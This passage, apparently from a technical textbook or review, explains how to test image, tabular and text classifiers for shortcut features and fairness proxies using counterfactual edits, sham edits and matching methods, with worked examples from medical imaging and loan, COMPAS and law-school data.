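Doctors may mark the lesions that worry them most, in which case even a sound model would give marked lesions higher predictions. This can't explain the paired shift of −0.23, which compares each lesion with itself. The sham's shift of −0.03 rules out that inpainting any area would lower the output by as much, but not that the edit caused damage only where the mark was, such as by leaving a faint trace of ink. The interval makes it unlikely that the shift is an accident of which 200 images the developer picked. It doesn't account for a fault that all the edits share, and in that case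 collecting more images would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The shift is large enough to change decisions. The flip rate is 23% after the real edit (95% interval about 18% to 29%) and 2% after the sham (about 1% to 5%). A developer should also split the flips by true label. If the lesion is benign, removing the mark corrected a false alarm. If it is malignant, the classifier had used the mark to reach the right answer and might miss the same cancer in a patient without a mark.

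The standard deviation is twice the size of the net shift, so the effect must vary a lot between images. One reason could be that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If the pen mark adds 2 to the logit of every image, removing it lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 for an image with a logit of 1, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 for an image with a logit of 6. The paired shift in logits is therefore worth computing too, since it would be the same for both images.

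### Coloured patches in skin-cancer images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, ran most of this procedure on a real shortcut. They used skin lesion images from ISIC, a public archive. Coloured patches, which are used to calibrate colour, appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard image network on 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing.

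To remove a patch, the researchers masked it and had an inpainting network fill the hole with skin. They trained this network only on images without patches, so it never learned to draw one. They also enlarged each mask slightly, because a leftover coloured rim could have led the network to restore the patch. To add a patch, they cut one out of a benign image and pasted it into a malignant one. They discarded the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

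The table shows the results for the original classifier and for one retrained on the training data with every patch inpainted. The mean absolute change is the average size of the changes in probability, regardless of direction.

| Edit | Classifier | Mean absolute change | Probability of true class fell, % | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Original | 0.268 | 99.7 | 21.1 |
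| | Retrained | 0.044 | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| Patch added to malignant images | Original | 0.462 | 98.9 | 69.5 |
| | Retrained | 0.206 | 93.4 | 33.5 |

Adding a patch reduced the original classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it detects, from 88.6% to 19.1%. With the patch, the classifier missed almost four in five of the cancers it would otherwise have detected.

The two flip rates differ so much partly because of where the predictions started. For benign images with a patch, the classifier predicted a probability of malignancy close to zero. The threshold was 0.4, so an average rise of 0.27 left most of these images still classified as benign. A developer who looked only at the flip rate for these images would have underestimated how much the classifier used the patches.

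Comparing images with and without patches, instead of editing them, would have overstated the patches' effect. The classifier correctly classified 99.9% of the benign images with a patch and 53.7% of those without one, a gap of 46 points. But when Nauta and colleagues removed the patches, accuracy on the images that had them fell only to 78.8%, a drop of 21 points. They suggest that patches may occur more often in images that are easy to classify, which would account for the rest of the gap.

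They also made two kinds of sham edit. For one, they inpainted random ellipses near the borders of images that had no patch. Sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that the classifier gets right, rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. In many of the images with a large change, the ellipse had covered part of the lesion. In a few, it had erased ruler markings, which are more common in malignant images and so may be another shortcut. For the other, they inpainted the exact area of the malignant images that the added patch had covered. The predictions stayed close to the originals, which shows that the drop was caused by the patch and not by the loss of whatever lay beneath it.

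The repair was only partly successful. Removing a patch made almost no difference to the retrained classifier, and sensitivity and specificity on the full test set changed by less than four points. But adding a patch to a malignant image still flipped a third of the predictions, and sensitivity fell from 83.9% to 51.2%. A developer who tested only removal would have missed this. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the patches were now unfamiliar, since the retraining data contained none. Removing a feature from the training data doesn't teach a classifier to ignore it, but showing the feature equally often in both classes might. SPIRE, which retrains image classifiers on edited photographs, is based on that idea.

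The repair may also have introduced a new shortcut. Only benign images had patches, so only benign images were inpainted, and the classifier could have learned to treat inpainted skin as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Nauta and colleagues raise this possibility and see little evidence for it, but in their results the random ellipses shifted the retrained classifier towards "benign" about twice as much as the original. The ellipses lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the original, and raised its specificity by 4.6 points, compared with 2.2. Nauta and colleagues suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if the problem arises.

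### Editing a pacemaker or a smile

A calibration patch has clear edges, so a mask and an inpainting network can remove it. Wires and tubes in an X-ray cross bones and lungs, and a smile changes much of a face. For such features, *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* turns its explainer, FastDiME, into an editor by aiming it at the shortcut instead of the label. The researchers train a separate classifier to recognise the shortcut, such as a pacemaker, and use it to steer the denoising towards "no pacemaker". At each step, FastDiME gives this classifier its quick estimate of the clean image, which it calculates from the noisy image $x_t$:

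$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the original signal remains at step $t$. Halfway through, FastDiME also starts comparing the denoised estimate with the original X-ray. It draws a mask around the areas that differ most and resets everything outside it, so nobody has to outline the pacemaker by hand. Editing 1,000 faces took 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the older DiME.

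The researchers produce the edit without using the model being tested. They then feed that model the original and the edited image and record the change in its output. They report the mean absolute change and the mean signed change, calculated as original minus edited. The table reverses that sign, so its paired shift is edited minus original.

To test whether these measures track reliance on a shortcut, the researchers trained three classifiers for each task. The shortcut appeared in 100% of the positive training examples for one classifier, 75% for another and 50% for the third. At 50%, it carried no information about the label.

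| Task and shortcut | Positives with shortcut, % | Mean absolute change | Paired shift, shortcut removed | Paired shift, shortcut added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
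| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Age, smile | 100 | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
| | 75 | 0.17 | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| | 50 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The mean absolute change rises with the strength of the correlation in all four tasks, as it should, but it is 0.12 even for the balanced pacemaker classifier, whose paired shifts are only 0.01 and 0.02. An edit disturbs each prediction a little, and these disturbances can't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged. The signed paired shift is therefore the safer measure, and a mean absolute change of 0.12 is evidence of a shortcut only if a control model scores clearly lower.

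If a classifier relies on smiles, adding a smile and removing one should move its output in opposite directions. For the balanced age classifier, both edits lowered the output, so they probably changed something other than the smile. The paper shows examples of FastDiME altering more of a face than intended.

The chest-drain results show why it matters to check that an edit worked. With the strongest correlation, adding a drain raised the output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, possibly because FastDiME often failed to remove the drain. In a separate test on images that contained the shortcut, using FastDiME to remove pacemakers changed the shortcut classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76, while using it to remove chest drains changed it by only 0.22. If most of the drain is still visible, an unchanged prediction is weak evidence about whether the suspected model uses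 drains.

One can also detect these shortcuts by comparing the AUC on test data that has the correlation with the AUC on balanced test data. For the most biased pacemaker classifier, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.58. But as the paper points out, if pacemakers tend to occur together with text markers, the AUC can't show which of the two the classifier uses. Editing the images can, and it doesn't require diagnoses for the test images.

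### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

One disease can also serve as a shortcut for another. Very sick patients often have several findings at once, so a model that detects any abnormality may raise its predictions for all of them. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image editor to test for this. RoentMod combines RoentGen, a diffusion model that draws chest X-rays from text prompts, with a general program for modifying images. It adds noise to a real X-ray, then denoises it according to a prompt such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs). This requires no further training and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

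A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic. They saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for six of the eight findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) dropped those two. In the preprint, the researchers acknowledged that the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which might have made the results too optimistic. For the published version, they mixed 504 edited images with as many real ones, and the readers judged 97% of the edited ones realistic.

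The readers also found abnormalities that were not in the prompt. When the prompt was "edema", 92% of the images showed an enlarged heart. This makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other prompted finding.

Cooke and colleagues took X-rays without any findings, added one of six diseases, and ran four existing models on both versions. Because the models' probabilities are not comparable, the researchers converted each output to a percentile of that model's predictions for the whole dataset. In all four models, adding one disease changed the predictions for the other five. Predictions from ElixrB, a large model from Google, rose most for pneumonia and edema, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ showed the least sign of shortcuts overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every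 finding by 20 to 58 points.

Some of these increases are correct. If the edit actually enlarged the heart, a good model should predict an enlarged heart. If the model becomes more confident of a hernia because the lungs contain fluid, the increase is harder to justify. Cooke and colleagues compared the predictions with how often their readers had seen each pair of findings together, which helps separate the two cases.

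The experiment had no sham edit, however. Only the edited images had passed through the generator, so traces it left could also have changed the predictions. Both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to predict edema whichever disease RoentMod had added. That could be a shortcut, or the generator may leave a haze that resembles fluid. Running the same X-rays through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal chest would have helped distinguish these explanations. Heatmaps from one of the other models provide some support for the shortcut. When that model predicted a disease that was absent, its heatmaps highlighted the disease that RoentMod had added.

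Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. They used their readers' findings to label the synthetic images, so an X-ray with added edema received a label of about 0.92 for an enlarged heart instead of 0 or 1. The table compares the new model's AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images. PadChest is a collection from a Spanish hospital, and neither model trained on it.

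| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

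The gains at the Spanish hospital are smaller, except for hernia, and the result for lung masses is slightly worse. The gains also don't prove that the new model stopped using shortcuts, because RoentGen was trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, and its synthetic images gave the new model indirect access to data that the older model didn't have.

Repeating the edits on the new model is a more direct check. The model mostly stopped raising its predictions for unrelated diseases, but it now tended to underpredict a disease when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to the synthetic training images, each of which had exactly one added disease, and suggest adding several at once. RoentMod produced both the training images and the test images, so the model may have learned only how to handle RoentMod's images. Images from a different editor, or from real patients with two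 diseases, would provide a stronger test.

### Edits that carry other features along

As with RoentMod's enlarged hearts, an editor that changes one feature may also change whatever usually accompanies it, because the editor learns from data with correlations of its own. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) describes the same problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain. A diffusion model that removes the collapsed lung from an X-ray may remove the drain too. If the prediction then changes, nobody can tell which of the two was responsible.

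Their editor, RadEdit, uses two masks. It follows the prompt only inside an "edit" mask, and after every denoising step it restores the original content inside a "keep" mask, which might cover the drain. The rest of the image can change slightly so that everything still fits together. This works only if the two features occupy different places, so it would not help with a pen mark drawn across a lesion. For their medical images, the FastDiME researchers used only patients with the disease to train the classifier that recognises the shortcut, so that it couldn't learn to use the disease as a sign of the pacemaker.

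Whatever the editing method, someone should inspect a sample of the edited inputs for changes to the task feature, or run detectors for the features most likely to change along with the suspected one. This check also bounds how much such changes can affect the measured shift. In the pen-mark example, suppose a dermatologist finds that the edit altered the lesion in 10 of the 200 images. A probability can't change by more than 1, so those images account for at most 10/200 = 0.05 of the net shift of 0.20. The developer can then drop them and recompute the shift.

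### Traces of the editor

A model may respond to blur, a visible seam or an unusual texture left by the edit. Pérez-García and colleagues found that an earlier editing method could leave sharp breaks at the border of the mask. A sham edit can reveal such effects only if it leaves the same traces, so it should use the same tool and settings, and a mask of similar shape at a similar distance from the task feature. If the real edit adds an object, the developer can make the sham edit by pasting in something neutral of the same size, such as a piece of skin from another image.

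Some editors redraw the whole image, which leaves no untouched area to compare with. In that case, the sham edit is to run the image through the editor without requesting a change. Cohen and colleagues used the decoded original as their baseline for the same reason.

A control model that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut, like the balanced classifiers in the FastDiME experiment, is useful here too. If its output shifts as much as the suspected model's, the edit probably changed something besides the suspected feature. Repeating the test with an editor that works differently can also help, because the two editors are unlikely to leave the same traces.

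### Two features that each suffice

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a probability of 0.9 if the image contains a pen mark, a ruler or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. In an image with both, removing only the pen mark leaves the probability at 0.9, and so does removing only the ruler. A developer who tests each feature separately might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither.

When two suspected features often appear together, the developer should test four versions of each image: the original, one without the first feature, one without the second, and one without either. In this example, removing both at once lowers the probability by 0.7, but that result alone doesn't show how much each feature contributes. The developer can also add one feature to images that have neither to see whether the model responds to it. Here, adding a pen mark raises the probability from 0.2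 to 0.9.

The task feature can hide a shortcut in the same way. If a lesion is obviously malignant, the prediction may stay high after the pen mark is removed, even though the mark alone would have been enough to raise it. Pérez-García and colleagues address this by reversing the usual edit, removing the collapsed lung and keeping the chest drain. Their classifier still predicted a collapsed lung in these images, which shows that it was detecting the drain.

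### Shifts too small to matter

With enough images, almost any shift becomes statistically significant. If the standard deviation is 0.40, a test on 10,000 images can distinguish a net shift of 0.01 from zero, but a shift that small would rarely change a diagnosis. Developers should decide before the test how large a shift would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies above or below that size. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the feature is harmless if it also includes shifts large enough to cause harm.

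A large change in an image's percentile rank can reflect a small change in its predicted probability. When almost all of a model's predictions for a rare disease are close to zero, a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 could move an image up by dozens of percentile points and still leave it far below the threshold for a diagnosis. Cooke and colleagues therefore report the median probabilities as well as the percentiles.

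The flip rate is closer to what matters in use, provided the developer computes it at the deployed system's threshold and counts flips in each direction separately. Otherwise, random flips, like those from bending the Two4Two animals, can look like reliance on a feature.

A feature's overall effect also depends on how often it occurs in practice. If 10% of a clinic's images contain a pen mark and removing it would flip 23% of those predictions, the mark determines about 2.3% of the clinic's results. A small average shift can also include a serious effect on a few people. A net shift of −0.02 could mean that every prediction falls slightly, or that 5% of them fall by 0.40 and the rest stay the same. A histogram of the individual shifts would distinguish these cases. If the large shifts are concentrated in one hospital or skin tone, the developer should report that group's results separately.

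## Finding proxies in tabular models

In a table, the features already have names, so a developer can make a targeted edit by typing a new value, without masks or diffusion models. But switching a protected attribute such as ethnicity or sex tests only whether the model uses that column. Many models never receive ethnicity as an input, so changing it can't affect their output, even though the applicant's postcode may carry much the same information.

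### A loan model without ethnicity

Take an invented lender that scores applicants by

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} + 0.5 \times \text{postcode index}$$

and approves every loan with a score of 5 or more. Both inputs run from 0 to 10. An applicant from group A has an income of 6 and a postcode index of 5, scores 5.5 and gets the loan. Ethnicity isn't in the formula, so flipping it leaves the score at 5.5.

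Suppose that members of group B have long had trouble renting or buying in districts with a high index. A causal model then predicts that this applicant, as a member of group B, would have lived where the index is 3. The score would be 4.5, and the lender would refuse the loan. The postcode index is a proxy for group membership, but the flip did not reveal this because the index stayed the same.

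Flipping can also raise a false alarm. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges them. Adding race as an input to a linear model corrects this, because the model can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race. Flipping race while keeping the car's colour fixed would then change the price, even though the model uses race to remove the overcharge.

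As an invented example, suppose the preference for red equals aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race. The model predicts risk as the preference minus 1 for them, and as the preference itself for everyone else. A member with an aggressiveness of 2 has a preference of 3 and a predicted risk of 2. A driver of another race with the same aggressiveness would have a preference of 2 and the same predicted risk. But changing only the race entry for the first driver leaves the preference at 3 and raises the prediction to 3, which looks like discrimination.

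### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if its predictions stay the same when the protected attribute changes along with everything it causes:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, $a'$ is any other value, and $x$ stands for the other recorded features. $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the person would get if someone set the attribute to $a'$ and let its effects follow, while the person's background variables (unrecorded causes outside the model) stayed the same. The equation must hold for every possible prediction $y$.

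The calculation takes three steps. In the loan example, suppose the postcode index equals $4 + u$ in group A and $2 + u$ in group B, where $u$ stands for everything else that affects where a person lives. Suppose also that group membership has no effect on income.

1. Infer the background variables. An applicant from group A with an index of 5 must have $u = 1$.
2. Intervene. Set the group to B and keep $u$ at 1.
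3. Predict. The index becomes $2 + 1 = 3$, and the loan model gives a score of 4.5.

In most real cases, the data narrow $u$ down only to a range of likely values, so the last step gives a distribution of scores.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data from 21,790 American law students. They assumed that a student's unobserved "knowledge" affects earlier grades, the entrance exam score and first-year grades at law school, and that race and sex also affect all three. One predictor of first-year grades used every feature, and an "unaware" predictor used only the earlier grades and the exam score. Changing race in the causal model shifted both predictors' results, though the unaware predictor's shifted less. Changing sex made hardly any difference, because the estimated effects of sex on grades and scores were small. The test used data simulated from the assumed causal model, so it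 shows a fault in the predictors only if that model is roughly right.

A predictor always meets the criterion if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence. Kusner and colleagues built two of these. The first used the inferred knowledge, and the second used what remained of the grades and exam scores after subtracting the values expected from race and sex. Their root mean squared errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for the predictor that used every feature and 0.894 for the unaware one.

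### What the developer has to assume

The method needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. At the weakest level, the developer needs to know only which recorded features the protected attribute does not influence, and the predictor uses only those. The law school data had no such features. The next level adds hidden variables such as knowledge. At the strongest level, each feature is an exact function of its causes plus an error term, as in the loan example.

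Data can rule out some graphs, but they can't determine the equations. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even observations from experiments. In the loan example, suppose $u$ is distributed symmetrically around zero and we replace group B's equation with $2 - u$. The distribution of the index in group B stays exactly the same, so we couldn't tell the equations apart from any data about the two groups. But someone with $u = 1$ would have an index of 1 in group B instead of 3. For an applicant with an income of 8 and an index of 5, the counterfactual score is 5.5 under the first equation and 4.5 under the second, and the loan stays approved only under the first.

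The second equation is far-fetched, since it puts the people who would live in group A's best districts into group B's worst ones. But that judgment relies on general knowledge about housing. Kusner and colleagues accept this and treat such equations as provisional conjectures. If several causal models seem plausible, a developer should run the audit under each and report where the results differ.

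Some doubt that causal methods are worth the extra effort. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which only requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. One half of the argument is that if predictions depend only on background variables, and these have the same distribution in every group, the predictions must too. Rosenblatt also found that two simple benchmark algorithms beat three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. Checking for parity is not enough to find proxies, because a model can approve both groups at similar rates and still use a proxy.

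### Searching the suspect columns

Without a causal graph, the developer can run an explainer that is allowed to change only the columns that could be proxies, such as postcode or school. For the first loan applicant, the decision flips once the postcode index falls below 4. The two groups' average postcode indexes differ by 2 points, so a drop of that size is realistic.

This search shows that the model uses the column, but not whether the column carries information about the group. To find out, the developer can train a small classifier to predict group membership from the suspect columns, using people whose group is known. The classifier can also reveal columns that identify the group only in combination.

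DiCE, the method of Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, lets the user choose which features may change and within what range. It was meant for advising rejected applicants, who can't change their race, so one would normally hold race fixed. A developer can do the opposite, freeing race and its possible proxies and freezing everything else. DiCE looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at once:

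$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

The first two terms work as in the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with $y$ as the desired output. The determinant term favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if $d = 1$. Favoring varied counterfactuals gives a proxy some chance of appearing even when a smaller change to another feature would flip the prediction.

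Mothilal and colleagues ran DiCE on a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, to predict who would reoffend. The counterfactuals for one defendant showed that the model would have recommended bail if the defendant had been Caucasian, or if the charge had been a misdemeanor instead of a felony. The change in race suggests that the model used its race column. Counterfactuals that change several features at once are harder to interpret. For a 22-year-old woman in a census dataset, one counterfactual with a high predicted income changed her education, age, marital status and sex. A developer could restore these values one at a time to see which changes were needed to flip the prediction.

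It's also worth running every counterfactual through the model again. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) found that models trained on original data performed notably worse on counterfactuals from DiCE, so some of the counterfactuals may have been on the wrong side of the models' decision boundaries.

### Matching people across groups

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, compare each person with a realistic counterpart from the other group. Their method, also called FlipTest, pairs the groups by optimal transport. Among all one-to-one pairings $g$ of the $n$ people in one group with the $n$ people in the other, it seeks the one with the smallest average distance:

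$$\min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i, g(x_i))$$

The cost $c$ is the squared L1 distance. The exact pairing is slow to compute for large datasets and changes a lot from sample to sample, so Black and colleagues train a generative network to produce approximate counterparts.

They then run the model on both members of each pair. The people whose prediction differs from their counterpart's form the flipset. A "transparency report" ranks the features by how much, and how consistently, people in the flipset differ from their counterparts.

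One test used records behind a Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting. Black and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that relied on age and narcotics arrests, because narcotics arrests were correlated with race. Race was not an input. Of the 3,683 black people whom the classifier rated as high risk, 1,290 had a white counterpart whom it rated as low risk. Only 4 of 37,877 flipped in the other direction. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this imbalance, since a trial with two identical groups gave 167 flips one way and 148 the other. The transparency report correctly ranked narcotics arrests first.

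Black and colleagues also show that equal treatment on average can hide a proxy. They trained a model on invented job applicants, described by work experience and hair length, using an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates. The model hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Yet it hired 1,215 women whose male counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired. The favoured women had much longer hair than their counterparts because the model used long hair as a proxy for being a woman, which put short-haired women with plenty of experience at a disadvantage.

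FlipTest needs no causal graph, but reading its pairs as counterfactuals still requires an assumption. With a single feature, the optimal pairing matches people by rank, the highest with the highest. In the loan example, it would pair an index of 5 in group A with an index of 3 in group B, as the first causal equation did. This pairing gives the right counterfactual only if people would keep their rank in the other group.

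On the law school data, the two approaches agreed closely. Black and colleagues found 835 flips with matching and 811 with the causal model of Kusner and colleagues, although the black applicants flagged by matching tended to have higher grades and exam scores. Matching is less reliable when the groups are very different. Among the Chicagoans with a truly high score on the police list, the white people were all quite young, so FlipTest paired some older black people with younger white ones, and the resulting flips reflected the age gap.

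### Summaries for whole groups

Individual counterfactuals don't show whether it is generally harder for one group to get accepted than another. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduces AReS, a method that summarises them as two-layer rules. The outer condition picks out a group, such as foreign workers, and the inner rule gives a change that would get its rejected members accepted. AReS searches for a short list of rules that work, cover many people and require only small changes. The developer can then compare the changes each group would need.

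GLOBE-CE, the method of Ley and colleagues, finds one direction of change $\delta$ for a whole group and lets the distance vary from person to person:

$$x' = x + k\,\delta$$

GLOBE-CE tries random changes of equal size, keeps the one that flips the most predictions, and finds the smallest scaling factor $k$ that makes it work for each person. For a neural network trained on the HELOC credit dataset, AReS found a successful change for only 5.4% of rejected applicants after almost three hours, while GLOBE-CE found one for 93% in less than five seconds. When a method covers few people, they may not be typical of their group, so comparing groups can suggest a bias that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

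Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on a model that required one racial group to change twice as many features as others. Of the people who saw the AReS rules, 90% noticed a bias, compared with two of the ten who saw averages of individual counterfactuals. But this model was itself a set of rules in the AReS format, which made the task easier. When they planted a bias in a logistic regression model, 88.9% noticed it with either method. In the later GLOBE-CE user study, AReS misled most participants about which group was worse off.

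Even an accurately measured difference between groups doesn't prove that a model uses a proxy. If group B had lower incomes, its members would need larger changes to get a loan even from a lender that ignored postcodes. Comparing applicants with the same income would isolate the effect of the postcode index. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can mask biases, especially against small groups, or report biases that don't exist. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings and showing how often each rule works.

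### "The same person of another race"

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that counterfactuals about race make sense. They build on Kohler-Hausmann, who argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science. They argue that imagining the same person with a different race requires treating race as a biological trait that can be swapped, a view they consider scientifically outdated. If race is instead a product of history and social power, it isn't clear what would remain of the person after the swap, and if races don't exist at all, there is nothing to swap.

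Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Experimenters already change one aspect, perceived race, by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what the perception of race is, so the developer must first say what the category means.

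The objection is strongest against the claim that the loan applicant "would have lived" in a district with an index of 3, and much weaker against the claim that replacing 5 with 3 in the postcode column lowers the score to 4.5, which is true whatever race is. Black and colleagues likewise say that FlipTest doesn't aim to show a causal link between the protected attribute and the output. These weaker claims are enough to start investigating the model, but they don't prove that a lender refused a particular person because of race.

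Kasirzadeh and Smart end with a list of questions that developers should answer before using such counterfactuals. Two seem especially useful for an audit: what the category means in this dataset (for example, the ethnicity applicants ticked on a form), and what justifies holding the other features fixed while the category changes.

### Impossible rows, distances and rival counterfactuals

An explainer that changes columns independently can describe people who couldn't exist. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of someone getting a higher degree while becoming younger, and they filter out such results with simple causal rules. An impossible row still shows how the model computes its output, but the training data contained nothing like it, so the model may behave differently on it than on real applicants. FlipTest largely avoids this problem because its counterparts resemble real members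 of the other group.

The choice of distance matters as much in tables as in images. DiCE counts any change to a categorical feature as 1, so by default changing race adds as much distance as changing the criminal charge. AReS can learn how hard each feature is to change from experts who compare features in pairs, but Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated those judgements at random in their experiments. FlipTest also depends on a distance, so rescaling one feature can change who is paired with whom. Editing one column directly requires no distance, but for methods that do require one, a developer can repeat the audit with several distances and see which findings hold.

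One person may also have many equally good counterfactuals, only some of which change the suspected proxy. This is a serious problem for a lender that has to give an applicant one explanation. It matters less in debugging, because a single counterfactual that flips the decision by changing only the postcode proves that the decision depended on the postcode. If no counterfactual in the set changes the postcode, the developer still has to edit that column directly, as with race in the law school network of Wachter and colleagues.

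### Deciding whether a proxy is illegitimate

A feature can correlate with a protected attribute and still be relevant to the task. In the invented hiring data, men and women differed in work experience as well as hair length, and an employer has good reason to consider experience. Black and colleagues propose that a domain expert judge which features are relevant, and add that even experience may be a poor justification if the gap comes from earlier discrimination.

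A developer can first check whether the feature predicts the outcome within each group. If the postcode index doesn't predict missed payments within either group, it is useful to the lender only as a stand-in for the group, and there is little reason to keep it. Passing this check doesn't rule out a proxy, though. In the insurance example, having a red car predicts accidents within each race, but pricing by colour alone still overcharges one race. Car colour carries both relevant and irrelevant information, so the developer should try to remove the irrelevant part rather than the whole column.

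The outcome in the data may also be biased. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so the neighbourhood predicts arrests very well even if people there break the law no more often than elsewhere. In such a case, a feature's predictive value doesn't justify using it.

Which people to compare also depends on whether prior arrests are a sound basis for the prediction. Black and colleagues gave one invented group more prior arrests than another and used a model that rated people with two or more arrests as high risk. FlipTest flagged 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the group with more arrests. FairTest, an older tool that compares people with similar records, found a gap between the groups overall, but the gap shrank in every subgroup it examined. If prior arrests are a sound basis, FairTest makes the fairer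 comparison. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, comparing people with equal numbers of arrests hides that bias, and FlipTest's result deserves more weight.

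## Text classifiers and reward models

Removing a negation from a sentence without changing its meaning requires rewriting the sentence, which may also change its length, tone and vocabulary. Language models now do most of this rewriting. Developers can use them to make hundreds of targeted edits with little effort, but have to find out what else the edits changed.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models both to propose spurious features and to edit them out. Its main test case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that a classifier can exploit, such as using words like "never" and "not" more often in contradictions than in other hypotheses.

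### Patterns as executable rules

In the first stage of UNMASK, GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns, and for each pattern it writes a one-line Python rule that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One rule checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. UNMASK later uses the same rules to count each pattern in the data, confirm that an edit has removed it, and sort the training examples into groups for the repair.

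Language models are less reliable than code for such checks. Ravuru and Srivastava asked three models to detect ten simple patterns. The best model agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined two conditions.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule against its output on the source examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After Ravuru and Srivastava had discarded the rules that still failed and merged duplicates, 172 patterns remained. They filtered these statistically:

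1. On 70% of the examples, they tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. They kept associations with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
2. They repeated the test on the other 30% and kept the associations that held up.
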